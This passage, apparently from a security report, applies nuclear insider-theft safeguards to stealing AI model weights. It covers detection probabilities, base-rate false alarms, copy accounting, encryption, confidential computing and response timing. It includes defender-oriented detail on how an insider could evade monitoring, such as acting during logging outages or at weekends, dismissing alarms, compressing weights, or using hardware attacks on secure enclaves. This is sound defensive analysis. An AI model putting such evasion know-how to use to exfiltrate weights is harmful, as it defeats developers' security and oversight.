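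An insider can also choose when to act. Suppose all three monitors in the first example depend on one logging system that is down a fifth of the time, and that 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 are averages that include the outages. While the system is running, the probabilities are 0.25, 0.375 and 0.625, which combine to 82%. Including the outages, the chance of catching a thief who acts at a random time is 66%. The chance of catching a thief who waits for an outage is zero. The evaluator should therefore use the probability at the insider's best moment, not the average. The IAEA asks evaluators to consider emergencies that empty a building, and a developer could run its tests on its most chaotic days as well as on ordinary ones.

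Authority over the monitoring is an even greater problem. Durán and Wyss ranked the insiders at an imaginary nuclear facility. First was a security police officer who staffed a security post, had access to the alarms and assessed them. Second was a custodian who took the inventories and could reach the accounting records. In the invented example for an AI developer, an insider who reviews the alarms from the second and third steps could reduce the probability of detection at both steps to zero, lowering the overall chance of detection from 72% to 20%.

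A developer can reduce this risk by sending alarms about its security staff to someone outside their team. It should also calculate P separately for each person who can change a detection rule, dismiss an alarm or delete a log, because an estimate based on ordinary engineers will be far too high for these people.

Some dependence between steps helps the defender. Durán and Wyss modelled a facility that goes on heightened alert when a check suggests that material is missing, which makes the later steps riskier for the thief. An unexplained alarm about weights could do the same if the developer then watched the account more closely. Few alarms will lead to closer watching if staff have seen hundreds of false ones that month.

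### Where the probabilities come from

Al-Ayat and colleagues acknowledged that evaluators judge the effectiveness of safeguards subjectively and often disagree. They therefore changed each assumption to see how much the result moved. In the three-step example, lowering the chance of detection at the last step from 0.5 to 0.2 cuts the total chance of detection from 72% to 55%, whereas lowering the first from 0.2 to 0.1 cuts it only to 69%. A developer with limited time for testing should examine the last step most closely.

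A performance test replaces some of this judgement with observation, and the IAEA recommends using such tests to estimate detection probabilities. The obvious test for a developer is a red team exercise, in which a group plays the thief with the company's permission. The team attempts a single step or a whole theft with harmless files, and the developer records whether anyone notices and what they conclude.

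A few tests can't establish the detection rate precisely. If the developer catches 18 of 20 staged attempts, the observed rate is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 99%. Even if it catches all 20, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate is about 15%, by the rule of three. Twenty tests of one path also provide little evidence about paths that nobody has thought of.

Testing single steps is easier than testing a complete theft, because a red team can repeat one action many times. Tests of the complete theft can show whether the steps are independent. If the results for separate steps imply that the developer would catch 72% of complete attempts, and it catches far fewer than that, its measures probably share a weakness. A test is fair only if the people who review alarms do not know about it. Even then, a red team hired for a few weeks cannot easily imitate an employee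 who spends a year on the theft.

Red-team tests provide little evidence about how well a monitor works if it looks for worrying behaviour instead of a particular action. In 2013, Greitzer and Ferryman described three ways to evaluate such tools in *Methods and Metrics for Evaluating Analytic Insider Threat Tools*: comparing the tool with the judgement of experts, inserting known cases into ordinary data, and testing the tool on real cases whose outcome is known. They considered the third method the most rigorous, but suitable cases are rare.

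In their example of the first approach, ten experts rated the risk in 24 imaginary cases. The experts agreed fairly well with one another. A statistical model that gave each warning sign its own weight explained 60% of the variation in their ratings, while a simple count of warning signs explained 26%. Software can therefore imitate the experts, but the study did not test whether the experts can recognise a future thief.

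For the second approach, they described a program that analysed word choice in emails from 167 people. The researchers added writing by six notorious figures, including the CIA officer and Soviet spy Aldrich Ames and the eighteenth-century American traitor Benedict Arnold. These six scored highest on the program's measure of neuroticism. But the program had only 82 words by one of them, compared with an average of about 31,000 for each ordinary sender, and Arnold wrote long before email existed. Greitzer and Ferryman acknowledged the differences in format and period. Those differences, rather than disloyalty, may explain the high scores.

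### How accurate monitoring has been in studies

Insider detection has been studied extensively. *Insight into Insiders and IT* (Homoliak, Toffalini and colleagues, 2018) surveyed 214 works, chosen from an initial 322. By then, the CERT Division of Carnegie Mellon University, which studies computer security, had collected more than 1,000 real cases. But case histories rarely include complete computer logs for the thief and all the innocent colleagues, which researchers need to measure both detections and false alarms.

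Many researchers therefore use artificial logs created by Carnegie Mellon. *User-Based Sequential Modeling with Transformer Encoders for Insider Threat Detection* (2025) describes a popular version, r4.2, which simulates an organisation's 1,000 employees, 70 of them malicious, over 17 months. At the highest attempt rate considered earlier, one per 1,000 people per year, a real organisation of that size would have between one and two attempts on average in the same period. A later version, r6.2, has only five malicious users, and *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* (2026) warns that five are too few for broad claims about a population.

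Good results on artificial logs may not carry over to a real company. According to *Chimera* (2025), the designers of existing datasets invented both the normal behaviour and the thefts, and detectors often raise many false alarms when moved to a new setting. *Forensic-Oriented Intrusion Detection Using Synthetic Network Traffic Data and Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of network intrusions, measured how much performance can drop. It used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of alarms that are genuine with the share of genuine cases caught. On one real dataset, a detector scored 0.97 when trained on real data, 0.24 when trained only on synthetic data and 0.96 when trained on a mixture. That dataset recorded only seven features of the traffic, which made it hard to imitate, so the gap may be smaller elsewhere.

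*A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework Combining Multi-Agent Simulation, Layered SIEM Correlation* (2026) tested a method that raises an alarm only when there is supporting evidence. On 76,622 daily records from r4.2, of which 966 were malicious, the method cut false alarms from about 80 a day to 6.3. Another version produced only 0.42 false alarms a day but detected almost nobody. The data are synthetic, although the paper calls them real, so the test does not show how the method would perform on an actual company's logs.

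*An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection* (2025) tested two language models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o, on 381 ordinary log entries and four that represented insider threats. Both models found all four threats, but the sample is very small. A detector that catches only half of all threats would still find all four about 6% of the time. GPT-4o raised considerably more false alarms than Claude, and the study reports a false-alarm rate slightly above 10%.

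A single score can hide such differences. *OrgForge-IT* (2026), a test based on a simulated organisation, compared two other models with the same F1 score, 0.80. DeepSeek v3.2 had a false-positive rate of 2.1% on ordinary activity and reported three people for investigation. Llama 3.3 70B had a rate of 81.3% and reported 41. The second model would be useless to a security team, however many thieves it found, because it reports nearly everyone.

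Evidence from real organisations is harder to find and mostly concerns other threats. In 2007 Maloof and Stephens described ELICIT, a system for finding employees who gather information outside their duties. They developed it using a very large collection of recorded activity, and it detected 84% of cases with a false-positive rate of 1.5%. If that false-positive rate applied to each person, a single check of 2,000 innocent employees would flag about 30.

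Microsoft has reported better figures for a tool that detects attacks of all kinds. *GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (2026) found that customers at 208 organisations judged 80.1% of 1,088 alerts to be correct. The customers chose which alerts to grade, and their feedback was sparse. The feedback covers only alerts the tool raised, so it does not show how many attacks the tool missed.

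*ADR* (2026) describes a system at another company that monitored the work of AI agents and sent the most suspicious sessions to human analysts. The analysts judged 34% of these sessions to be genuine threats and 49% to be false alarms. The other 17% were real but harmless, mostly because the company's own security testers had caused them. It would be an excellent result if a third or more of the alarms for insider theft were genuine, but neither system was looking for an event as rare as insider theft, which might happen once in ten years.

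### Why most alarms will be false

Suppose that a developer checks 2,000 employees every day and that the check wrongly flags an innocent person 0.1% of the time. These are invented figures, and the rate is far lower than most of those above. The expected number of false alarms in a year is

2,000 × 365 × 0.001 = 730.

Suppose also that one employee attempts a theft that year and the check has a 90% chance of catching that person. The expected number of true alarms is then 0.9 out of 730.9, or about 0.12%.

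One thief a year among 2,000 people is a high rate. At the illustrative rate of one attempt per 10,000 people per year, the company would expect a true alarm once every five or six years, after roughly 4,000 false ones. Many of the analysts who handled the false alarms would have left by then.

Because thieves are rare, most alarms are false, as with background checks, even when a detector has a 90% detection rate and a 0.1% false-alarm rate. Assuming that such an alarm is probably right is an example of the base-rate fallacy, which Stefan Axelsson applied to computer intrusions in a 2000 paper. For the same reason, Microsoft's 80% cannot be applied to insider theft, and a test in which 7% of employees are malicious makes any detector look more useful than it would be in practice.

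A small team can reasonably review two alarms a day, and careful review would catch the thief if the evidence were clear. But analysts may become less careful if they come to expect every alarm to be false. If they dismiss half of the genuine alarms, the chance of detection falls from 90% to 45%. Occasional staged thefts help keep reviews careful by giving analysts something to find, and they let the team measure how often analysts find it.

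A second, independent check can reduce the number of alarms that reach an analyst. If it passes 90% of true alarms and 5% of false ones, about 37 false alarms a year remain and 2.2% of all alarms are true. However, the overall chance of detection falls from 90% to 81%. Whether the second check is worthwhile depends on how much better the analysts work with 37 alarms a year than with 730.

Security teams often deal with false alarms more crudely, by adding exceptions to their detection rules. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) is about how these exceptions accumulate and persist in collections of rules. Each exception prevents some false alarms, but it may also remove the only alarm that a theft resembling the excluded activity would have set off. After a year of such changes, an earlier measurement of the detection probability may no longer be correct, so the developer should repeat its tests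 after changing its rules.

A shorter access list reduces the number of false alarms in proportion. With the same daily check, 50 people would produce about 18 false alarms a year. The share of true alarms rises to nearly 5% if the one thief is still among the 50. If the 50 are as likely to steal as everyone else, the share stays at 0.12%, though the analysts can spend 40 times as long on each alarm.

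Monitoring for a specific action should produce fewer false alarms than monitoring for strange behaviour. Thousands of employees work odd hours or open unfamiliar documents, but few should ever need to copy the complete weights of a leading model. The developer can require a stated reason for each copy and check it against a record of approved work. The published error rates mostly come from tools that look for general signs of disloyalty or intrusion, so they probably overstate the errors of a narrow rule about weight files, though only the developer's own tests can show by how much.

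An analyst also needs to know why the software raised an alarm, but the software's explanation may be misleading. *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* found that the features named as the cause of a person's suspicious score depended on whom that person was compared with. An analyst might therefore attribute an alarm to an employee's working hours when a comparison with other people would have pointed to file transfers.

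*Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Insider Threat* (Baweja, Barr and Murphy, 2025), a study for nuclear sites, warns that false positives can damage reputations and careers, and recommends that software support human judgement rather than replace it. With more than 800 false alarms for each true one, an alarm is a reason to check what happened to the files, but it is very weak evidence against the person whose account it names.

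## Which assumptions of physical protection fail for files that can be copied

Evaluators can divide a theft of weights into steps, as they do a theft of plutonium, but the chance of detection at each step depends on what is being stolen. Nuclear plants rely on the fact that their material has mass, gives off radiation and can be in only one place at a time. The table lists six assumptions that follow from these properties and how far each applies to weights.

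| Assumption | Nuclear material | Model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Theft leaves a gap | Missing mass shows up in the inventory | Fails: the original stays in place, so only records of access and movement can reveal a copy |
| The target passes an exit where detectors can find it | Detectors pick up radiation, or the metal that shields it | Mostly fails: a copy can leave over a network or on a small device |
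| The thief needs a goal quantity | About 8 kg of plutonium | Partly holds: a small fragment is probably useless, but a compressed model may work |
| Barriers buy time | Vaults and locks slow even authorised staff | Mostly fails: valid credentials open the file at once |
| Stolen material needs conversion | Days to months of work | Partly holds: the thief needs suitable computers and software, and the model loses value |
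| The target sits in few places | Dividing the stock leaves less in each place | Fails: every copy is the whole target |

### Accounting for copies through logs

Written as a formula, the balance used in nuclear material accounting is

unaccounted material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

Suppose a store starts with 500 kg, receives 100 kg, ships 80 kg and then measures 515 kg. It should hold 520 kg, so the 5 kg shortfall comes from either theft or measurement error.

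A developer could keep the same balance for copies of a model. If it starts with ten copies, creates four and deletes three, it should find 11. An insider's extra copy would show up as a surplus, but only while it remained on the developer's systems. Once the insider has moved it out and deleted the local version, the count is 11 again, just as it would be if nothing had been stolen.

Counting copies is still useful for finding forgotten ones. RAND accepts that researchers may leave untracked copies on internal servers, and asks developers either to block copies that break the storage rules or to search for them regularly.

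To find a theft, the developer has to account for movement. It can compare the number of times its storage systems sent out the complete weights with the number that approved work required. If storage sent them out 412 times in a week and approved jobs explain 411, somebody should investigate the other one. In this respect digital accounting is more precise than nuclear accounting. A plant that handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year with a measurement error of 1% could lose 80 kg without being sure of it. (Both examples use invented figures.)

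The developer's logs are precise only about the movements they record. Once a server loads the weights for an approved job, it holds a complete copy, and someone who controls the server might copy the weights without touching the storage system. The logs therefore have to cover every machine that holds a readable copy. If the developer logs nine of ten such machines and the thief uses the tenth, the logs have no chance of revealing the theft, even though they cover 90% of the machines.

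The IAEA asks operators to record who opened or tried to open sensitive information and when, and to protect these records against modification. Investigators can use them to draw up a list of suspects. RAND recommends storing such records in a system that accepts new entries but does not allow edits, and adds hardware protection for them at higher security levels.

An administrator who cannot edit old entries may still be able to stop the recording, limit what the system records or act through a colleague's account. A developer can make this harder by immediately sending each entry to a system that other people run and by treating any gap in the records as an alarm. Someone also has to review the records promptly, as the 19-month delay in the Google case shows.

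### Exits and barriers

The IAEA recommends searching people, vehicles and packages as they leave the inner area of a nuclear site. It advises operators to place metal detectors beside the radiation detectors at pedestrian exits, because a thief might use shielding to block the radiation. To hide the material's radiation, the thief has to carry something else that a guard may find.

Model weights have no comparable physical signature. A storage device that holds several terabytes can weigh less than 100 grams and looks the same whatever is on it. An employee who works remotely doesn't pass a guard at all. The equivalent of the plant's exit is every point where data can leave the protected network and every port that accepts a storage device. RAND recommends routine sweeps for unauthorised devices at its third security level, which it designed to withstand insiders and criminal groups. At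 the fourth level, it recommends banning devices near the servers that hold the weights.

On a network, the volume of data is a more reliable signal of theft than the content, because encryption or compression can disguise a file's contents but can't shrink a leading model to the size of an ordinary document.

Barriers at a nuclear site slow authorised employees as well as intruders. The IAEA advises operators to remove only the minimum amount of material from locked storage at a time, so a dishonest employee has to return repeatedly or find a reason to take more. An engineer whose credentials open the weight files faces no such obstacle. The IAEA also warns that an insider with privileged access might compromise physically separate systems remotely and at the same time, so keeping copies in different buildings does not help much either.

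The best remedy is to let most people do their jobs without being able to read the files. Researchers can usually run or fine-tune a model through software that doesn't give them access to the file itself. Some of the experts RAND interviewed wanted to cut the number of people with access to weights to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. Restricted software would narrow this disagreement, because it would let many people use the model without giving them the ability to copy it.

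A few employees will still need to handle the files, for instance to move a new model onto the servers that run it for customers. The developer can delay them with a compulsory waiting period. Suppose that every request to export weights waits 24 hours and that a reviewer needs four hours to investigate a suspicious one (both figures are invented). The system records the request before anything moves, so the reviewer has the full 24 hours to complete the investigation and stop a theft. The wait doesn't help if nobody reviews requests at weekends, or if the requester can also approve an exception. Apart from such rules, the main delay is the time it takes to transfer a large file.

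### How much of a model a thief needs

International inspectors set the goal quantity for plutonium at 8 kg, and a thief who has 4 kg can reach it by taking another 4 kg from a different plant. A thief cannot make a working model by combining halves of two unrelated models, because the weights from one training run work only with the other weights from that run.

A small part of a model is therefore probably worth very little. A language model passes its input through a series of layers, each working on the output of the one before, so a copy that lacks a large block of them is likely to produce nonsense. But a thief does not need every number. In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (2024), Andrey Gromov and colleagues removed up to half of the layers from some open models, with a little retraining to repair the damage, before scores on question-answering tests fell sharply.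 This does not show that any half of a model is enough, because the researchers had the whole model and could choose which layers to drop, while a thief with an incomplete copy would have to use whatever was in it.

Compression matters more for setting a goal quantity. Developers often store each parameter in fewer bits so that a model runs on cheaper hardware, usually with some loss of quality. Storing each parameter in half a byte instead of two bytes would shrink a two-terabyte model to half a terabyte. The Mistral model that leaked in 2024 was compressed, and people could still run it. A developer that counts only the loss of two terabytes as a complete theft would miss the theft of a usable copy a quarter of that size.

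A developer can measure the goal quantity for its own model by compressing it, removing parts and testing what remains. It should also allow for some retraining by the thief. The result is a better basis for an alarm than the original file size.

The IAEA requires operators to detect a protracted theft before the insider has accumulated a target quantity, on or off the site. A developer protecting weights would therefore have to add up suspicious transfers over months instead of starting from zero each day. If the developer retrains the model during a slow theft, the pieces from the old and new versions may not work together, but the thief could still finish by copying the rest from a backup of the old version.

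### Conversion and loss of value

Inspectors assume that turning stolen plutonium into weapon components would take about seven to ten days if it were metal, and one to three months if it were still in spent reactor fuel. That delay gives investigators time to look for it.

For weights, conversion means loading the file onto computers and writing or adapting software that matches the model's architecture. Holding a two-terabyte model takes at least 25 AI chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, or seven with 288 gigabytes, and running it takes additional memory. A company or state may already own these chips, and others can rent them. A well-prepared thief could probably run the model within days, or sooner if an accomplice had already supplied the software. The developer should not count on conversion to give it time to respond, particularly as recovering one copy would not show whether others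 exist.

The number of chips needed also depends on what the thief wants to do. One or two servers may be enough to run the model for a small group, but serving millions of people takes a data centre. Scarce hardware may therefore limit the use of a stolen model without preventing it.

Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so a stolen stock stays useful for as long as a thief could need it. A model loses much of its competitive value far sooner. One indication of how soon is how far the best open models, whose weights anyone can download, lag behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, put the lag at about one year in November 2024 and about three months on average in October 2025. The two estimates use different measures, and both are more than a year old, so they give a rough range rather than a current figure.

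Suppose a thief takes a model one month after its release and needs two weeks to get it running. If open models lag by three months, the thief would have about six weeks before a comparable model was free to download, or ten and a half months if they lag by a year. A model stolen before its release would give a longer advantage. The lag can also be longer than average in one area, such as finding software vulnerabilities, and a thief may want the model only for that capability.

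A stolen model also saves the thief less money as it ages. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a model that cost $100 million to train could be matched for about $35 million a year later and $12.5 million after two years. The rate may have changed since 2023, and anyone who trains a model from scratch also needs the methods and the data.

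An assessor should therefore reduce the estimated commercial loss over time but should not reduce the estimated risk of misuse at the same rate, because an old model keeps its dangerous abilities.

### Every copy is a complete target

If an operator divides 100 kg of plutonium equally among ten stores, a thief who empties one gets a tenth of the stock, but a thief who copies a model's weights from one of ten servers gets all of them. The IAEA warns that an insider might gather material from less protected areas until it amounts to a more dangerous category. An insider stealing weights doesn't need to do this, because even the least protected server holds a complete copy.

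RAND considers five settings in which developers have to protect models: training, research, internal use, public service and installation on another organisation's computers. Training produces extra copies because developers save intermediate versions in case a run fails, and one saved near the end may be almost as capable as the finished model. Backups add more copies. The IAEA wants operators to keep recovery files for sensitive computer systems in a separate, access-controlled area. This is sensible protection against sabotage, but a backup of model weights is another complete copy that an insider could steal.

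As an invented example, suppose that each copy has a 2% chance in a given year of being left with a serious weakness, and that these chances are independent. The chance of at least one weak copy is about 10% with five copies and 33% with 20, so the estimate should include the number of copies as well as the number of people. The chances may not be independent in practice, because a mistake in a shared template could expose all the copies together.

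Copies made for convenience are often the least protected. In one case RAND cites, a burglar stole a US Department of Veterans Affairs laptop in 2006 after an employee had taken it home with the records of about 26.5 million people. The authorities recovered it with the data apparently untouched. From its second security level upwards, RAND allows weights only on servers, never on laptops. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say this rule removes entire categories of attack.

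### What the digital form offers defenders

The most obvious advantage weights have over plutonium is that the developer can encrypt them. A thief cannot run an encrypted copy without the key. For this to work, the developer has to encrypt every copy, in storage and in transit, and control who can use the keys.

A 256-bit key is only 32 bytes, short enough to write on a slip of paper, so the model's size does not protect the key as it does the weights. The thief still needs the large encrypted file as well. An administrator who can obtain the key, or change who has access to it, can defeat the encryption. The IAEA advises operators to change encryption keys when an employee leaves. This stops the former employee from opening files encrypted with the new keys, but not from using a decrypted copy taken earlier.

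Binding the key to hardware stops an insider from carrying it out on a slip of paper. A hardware security module stores a key and uses it on request without revealing it. An insider can ask the module to decrypt something but cannot take the key, so an encrypted copy of the weights is useless elsewhere. The developer needs a module wherever it decrypts weights, and has to decide whether to keep a spare key in case one breaks. A thief could use that spare key, so for its highest security level RAND recommends keys that nobody can recover by another route. The developer must then accept that a fault could destroy access to the model. RAND also wants developers of security hardware to build modules designed for AI models.

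Even with a protected key, a server has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and its administrator might read them at that point. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this. The processor sets aside a protected area in which a program runs and keeps that program's data encrypted, or otherwise inaccessible, in memory. The process works as follows:

1. The server starts the program that will run the model inside the protected area.
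2. The chip signs a statement identifying that exact program.
3. A separate key service compares the statement with a list of approved programs.
4. If they match, the service releases the key into the protected area, where the program decrypts the weights.

A server administrator can then switch the program off but should not be able to read its data. The experts RAND consulted overwhelmingly agreed that the technology was an important next step, though in mid-2024 it was not ready for production use. Chipmakers and cloud providers have since offered it for AI work.

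Confidential computing has two main weaknesses against insiders. The first is that someone who can change the list of approved programs could approve one that copies the weights, so the developer has to prevent the people who run the servers from changing the list. The second is that someone with physical access to a server may be able to attack its hardware. In October 2025, researchers from the Georgia Institute of Technology and Purdue University described one such attack, TEE.fail. They placed a device costing less than $1,000 between a processor and its memory and extracted keys that the processor uses to prove which programs it is running. Chipmakers generally do not promise protection against such attacks. A data-centre technician might therefore be a threat even without being able to log in to the server.

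The size and rarity of the weight files also help detection. The IAEA suggests establishing a baseline for network traffic around sensitive computers and creating false targets to attract insiders. A developer could store a decoy that looks like the weights of an unreleased model. No one's job requires opening it, so an alarm from the decoy is much more likely to be genuine than one from software that looks for unusual behaviour. The decoy works only on people who do not know about it, so it would not catch the administrator who installed it.

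A developer can also mark each copy by making tiny changes to the weights that barely affect the model. Arthur Mensch said that the Mistral model that leaked in 2024 carried such a mark. Marks may deter insiders who fear identification more than detection, but they cannot stop a theft, and they help only if the developer obtains the stolen copy. The person who keeps the list of who received each marked copy could also remove a name from it.

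These tools concentrate trust in fewer people. Suppose they reduce the number of administrators who can read the weights from 300 to six, but the chance of detecting each attempt in time falls from 70% to 10% because those six control the safeguards. At the illustrative rate of one attempt per 10,000 people per year, expected thefts fall by a factor of about 17, from 0.009 to 0.00054 a year. The change is worthwhile, but the benefit would be smaller if a foreign service concentrated its recruiting on those six.

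### Classified documents and algorithmic insights

Intelligence agencies have long faced thefts in which the originals stay in place. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a US National Security Agency contractor who had worked as a systems administrator, copied a very large number of classified files. Officials told The New York Times that December that they might never know everything he had taken, in part because the Hawaii site where he worked did not have up-to-date monitoring software. No originals were missing, so without complete logs the agency could not list what he had copied.

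Documents are harder to protect than weights in most other respects. A single page can be valuable, so a thief has no minimum quantity to reach. People can photograph or remember a page, and whoever receives it needs no special hardware to use it. Experience with documents is a good guide to logging and to the power of administrators, but it probably overstates how easily someone could steal weights in small pieces.

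Algorithmic insights, the methods used to build models, are even harder to contain. In a study published in July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warned that some insights can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. They found no strong link between an insight's value and how difficult it is to steal. Participants in their expert workshop said that an idea as important as the attention mechanism, on which modern language models depend, could leak through an overheard phone call. Limits on outgoing data cannot stop such a leak, and former employees can still remember insights after a developer cancels their passwords.

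A person who steals an insight has more work to do, because using it takes computing power, data and skilled engineers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say the best protection is compartmentalisation, which means dividing knowledge so that few people have all of it. Against the most capable states, they consider travel restrictions and on-site living quarters. Such measures would disrupt research far more than locking down servers would.

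Brass-Gershovich and colleagues accept that a developer might reasonably protect its weights more strongly than its insights. Either way, an assessor should estimate the two risks separately, because they involve different numbers of people. Restricted software can leave only a few dozen people able to take the weights, but most of the research staff and many who have left could describe a valuable method.

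## Detection before the copy leaves compared with detection afterwards

Police may still recover stolen plutonium after inspectors find it missing, but a developer cannot recover stolen weights in the same way, because nobody can be sure that the thief kept only one copy. An estimate for weights therefore has to separate timely detection, which stops a usable copy from leaving, from late detection, which comes after one has left.

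### The last useful alarm

Detection is timely if the thief still needs more time to finish than the defender needs to respond. Sandia National Laboratories (2022) uses the term "critical point of detection" for the last point at which guards can detect an adversary and still have time to interrupt the act.

Suppose that an engineer needs six hours to send out a usable copy of the weights, and that the security team needs four hours to assess an alarm and cut the connection. An alarm in the first two hours of the transfer is timely, and any later alarm is late. If the team needs ten hours at weekends, even an alarm at the start of the transfer comes too late, and only an alarm at an earlier step can help. A thief who knows the team's working hours will start on a Saturday. (These times are invented.)

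The security writer Winn Schwartau applied the same comparison to computers under the name "time-based security". He illustrated it with a jewellery shop whose sensors detect a broken window in about a second. Calling the police takes 20 seconds, and they need another 20 to analyse the call. A faster sensor would save the shop almost no time, and the same is probably true for a developer whose analysts take hours to get to an alarm.

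Software can respond in seconds if the developer lets it cut the connection before anyone has assessed the alarm. Almost any alarm during the transfer then comes in time to stop it, but every false alarm interrupts somebody's work. The invented daily check, with its 730 false alarms a year, would cause two interruptions a day. Automatic blocking is therefore better suited to narrow rules about weight files than to general monitoring of behaviour.

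### Sandia's model of interruption

Response times vary, so an alarm just before the critical point may or may not be early enough. Bennett (1977), in *EASI*, presented a method that allows for this and runs on a programmable pocket calculator. EASI stands for Estimate of Adversary Sequence Interruption. For each step, it multiplies the chance that the first alarm comes there by the chance that the response then arrives in time, and adds up the results:

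P(interruption) = Σ P(first alarm at step i) × P(response in time after step i)

The first factor comes from the detection probabilities used in the step formula, reduced to allow for the chance that the alarm never reaches the response force. For the second factor, the user enters an average time and a standard deviation for each of the adversary's tasks and for the response.

A training exercise in Sandia National Laboratories' *Path Analysis* (2011) shows why the timing of detection matters. An attacker climbs two barriers, runs to a reactor building, breaks through the vehicle doors and a second door, and sets explosives beside the plutonium. The guards need 146 seconds on average to respond. The attacker needs another 164 seconds after reaching the building, but only 104 once the vehicle doors are open. The arrival at the building is therefore the critical point, the last one at which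 detection leaves the guards enough time on average.

The chance of detecting the attacker by then is about 81%, yet EASI gives only a 54% chance of interruption, mainly because the guards have just 18 seconds to spare and their response time has a standard deviation of 44 seconds. The exercise then improves the defences one at a time, keeping each earlier improvement.

| Defences | Critical detection point | Time left after it | Chance of interruption |
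|---|---|---|---|
| Guards respond in 146 seconds | Reaching the building | 164 seconds | 54% |
| Guards respond in 90 seconds | Breaking the vehicle doors | 104 seconds | 88% |
| Two minutes of extra delay at the plutonium | Breaking the second door | 165 seconds | 99% |
| An extra sensor on the inner fence | Breaking the second door | 165 seconds | 99% |

In the exercise, the chance of interruption rose from 54% to 99% without any new sensor, and adding one later did not change the result. A developer that measures only how often its monitors notice a staged theft would miss this kind of improvement, so it should also record how long the team takes to stop the theft.

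In the same course, the theft of fuel rods is complete only when the rods are off the site. The thief needs 140 seconds to get them out after picking them up, and the guards need 146 seconds to respond, so an alarm at pickup comes six seconds too late. Similarly, the theft of weights is complete when a usable copy leaves the developer's control, rather than when someone opens the files.

EASI analyses only one path at a time, and the path chosen may not be the weakest. It also treats the theft as one continuous sequence, whereas an insider can wait months between steps. The timing calculation still works for the final transfer, which has a definite beginning and end, as long as the evaluator does not count the months before it as time available for a response.

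Adams, Green and colleagues explain in *Between detection and neutralization* that a security system's effectiveness depends on the probability of interrupting an attack and the probability of defeating it afterwards, and that both depend on communications that analysts often take for granted. If one alert in ten goes to a mailbox that nobody reads, the probability of timely detection cannot exceed 90%. Interrupting a theft by cutting the connection saves the weights but may not reveal who was sending them, and that person can try again.

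### A different meaning of "timely" in nuclear safeguards

International inspectors also use the term "timely detection", but they mean detection after nuclear material has gone and before a state could turn it into a weapon. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* of 2001 bases the permitted delay on the conversion times mentioned earlier, which assume that the state has already built the facilities, tested the processes and made the other parts of the weapon.

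| Material | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, not irradiated | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as compounds | One month |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium, and thorium | 3–12 months | One year |

Under the glossary, detection times need to correspond only approximately to conversion times. For plutonium metal the match is poor, because a state could finish the components in ten days and inspectors could detect the diversion nearly three weeks later and still meet their one-month goal. The goals can be longer if the IAEA has concluded that a state has no undeclared nuclear material or activities. In the 2022 edition, the IAEA describes a newer approach that tailors inspections to each state, but conversion time still determines the timeliness requirements in the agency's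 standard criteria.

The IAEA also sets targets for the probability of detection. For checks based on material accounting, it uses 90% as a high probability and 20% as a low one, and it usually accepts a false-alarm probability of 5% or less. A developer could set a similar goal, such as a 90% chance of discovering a completed theft within three days.

Three days is a reasonable timescale because a well-prepared thief could probably run a stolen model within days. But governments can still try to prevent a weapon after a safeguards alarm, since a state has to assemble it after making the components. When a developer discovers a theft of weights on the third day, the recipient may already be using the model. The safeguards goals are all goals for late detection in the terms used here for weights, and a developer should not treat them as a substitute for stopping the copy.

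### Dividing the chance of detection in two

The earlier example of a theft in three steps had detection probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, which gave a 72% chance of detection overall. Suppose that the third measure is a review of outgoing traffic the next morning. By then the copy has left, so only the first two steps contribute to timely detection:

1 − (0.8 × 0.7) = 44%.

The review still catches half of the remaining 56%, so 28% of all attempts are detected late. In the formula for expected thefts, D, the share of attempts detected at any point, is 72%, and T, the share of detections that come in time, is about 61%.

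Applying EASI's method can lower the figure again. If the team responds in time to every alarm at the first step but only half of those at the second, the chance of timely detection is 0.2 + (0.8 × 0.3 × 0.5), or 32%. A developer could correctly report a 72% detection rate for this system, but the figure it needs is the chance of timely detection, which is less than half that.

### Comparing the expected harm

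Late detection may still reduce the harm from a theft. Let E be the chance of timely detection and L the chance of late detection given that the thief has completed the theft. Let h_late be the harm if the developer discovers the theft late, and h_unseen the harm if it never does. If a theft stopped in time does no harm, then

expected harm per attempt = (1 − E) × [L × h_late + (1 − L) × h_unseen].

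This example compares two invented security programmes, with h_unseen set at 100. Programme A spends its money on stopping thefts, with E = 0.6 and L = 0.1. Programme B spends its money on investigation, with E = 0.3 and L = 0.9.

| Harm after late detection | Programme A | Programme B |
|---|---|---|
| 20, as for material that the police can recover | 36.8 | 19.6 |
| 90, as for a file that the thief may have copied again | 39.6 | 63.7 |

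Programme B is much better than A for recoverable material but much worse for the file. B becomes the better choice when h_late is about 49, which means late detection has to prevent roughly half the harm. B also looks better on the most obvious measure, the share of attempts eventually detected, which is 93% for B and 64% for A.

The true value of h_late depends on who receives the weights. A company that sells products built on a stolen model might have to withdraw them once the theft became known, which could bring h_late well below 90. A foreign intelligence service can keep using the model in secret, so a figure near 100 is more realistic in that case.

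The formula also shows the benefit of running a check earlier. In the three-step example, with h_late at 90, the next-morning review gives an expected harm of 0.56 × 95, or about 53. If the developer runs the same review before releasing the data, with no improvement in accuracy, E rises to 0.72 and the expected harm falls to 28. A compulsory waiting period for exports of weights could therefore prevent nearly half of the expected harm.

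### What a developer can do after a theft

The IAEA's guidance on insiders includes measures to reduce the consequences of a theft and to locate and recover the stolen material. For model weights, full recovery is the least realistic of these aims because a court cannot check that a thief has surrendered every copy.

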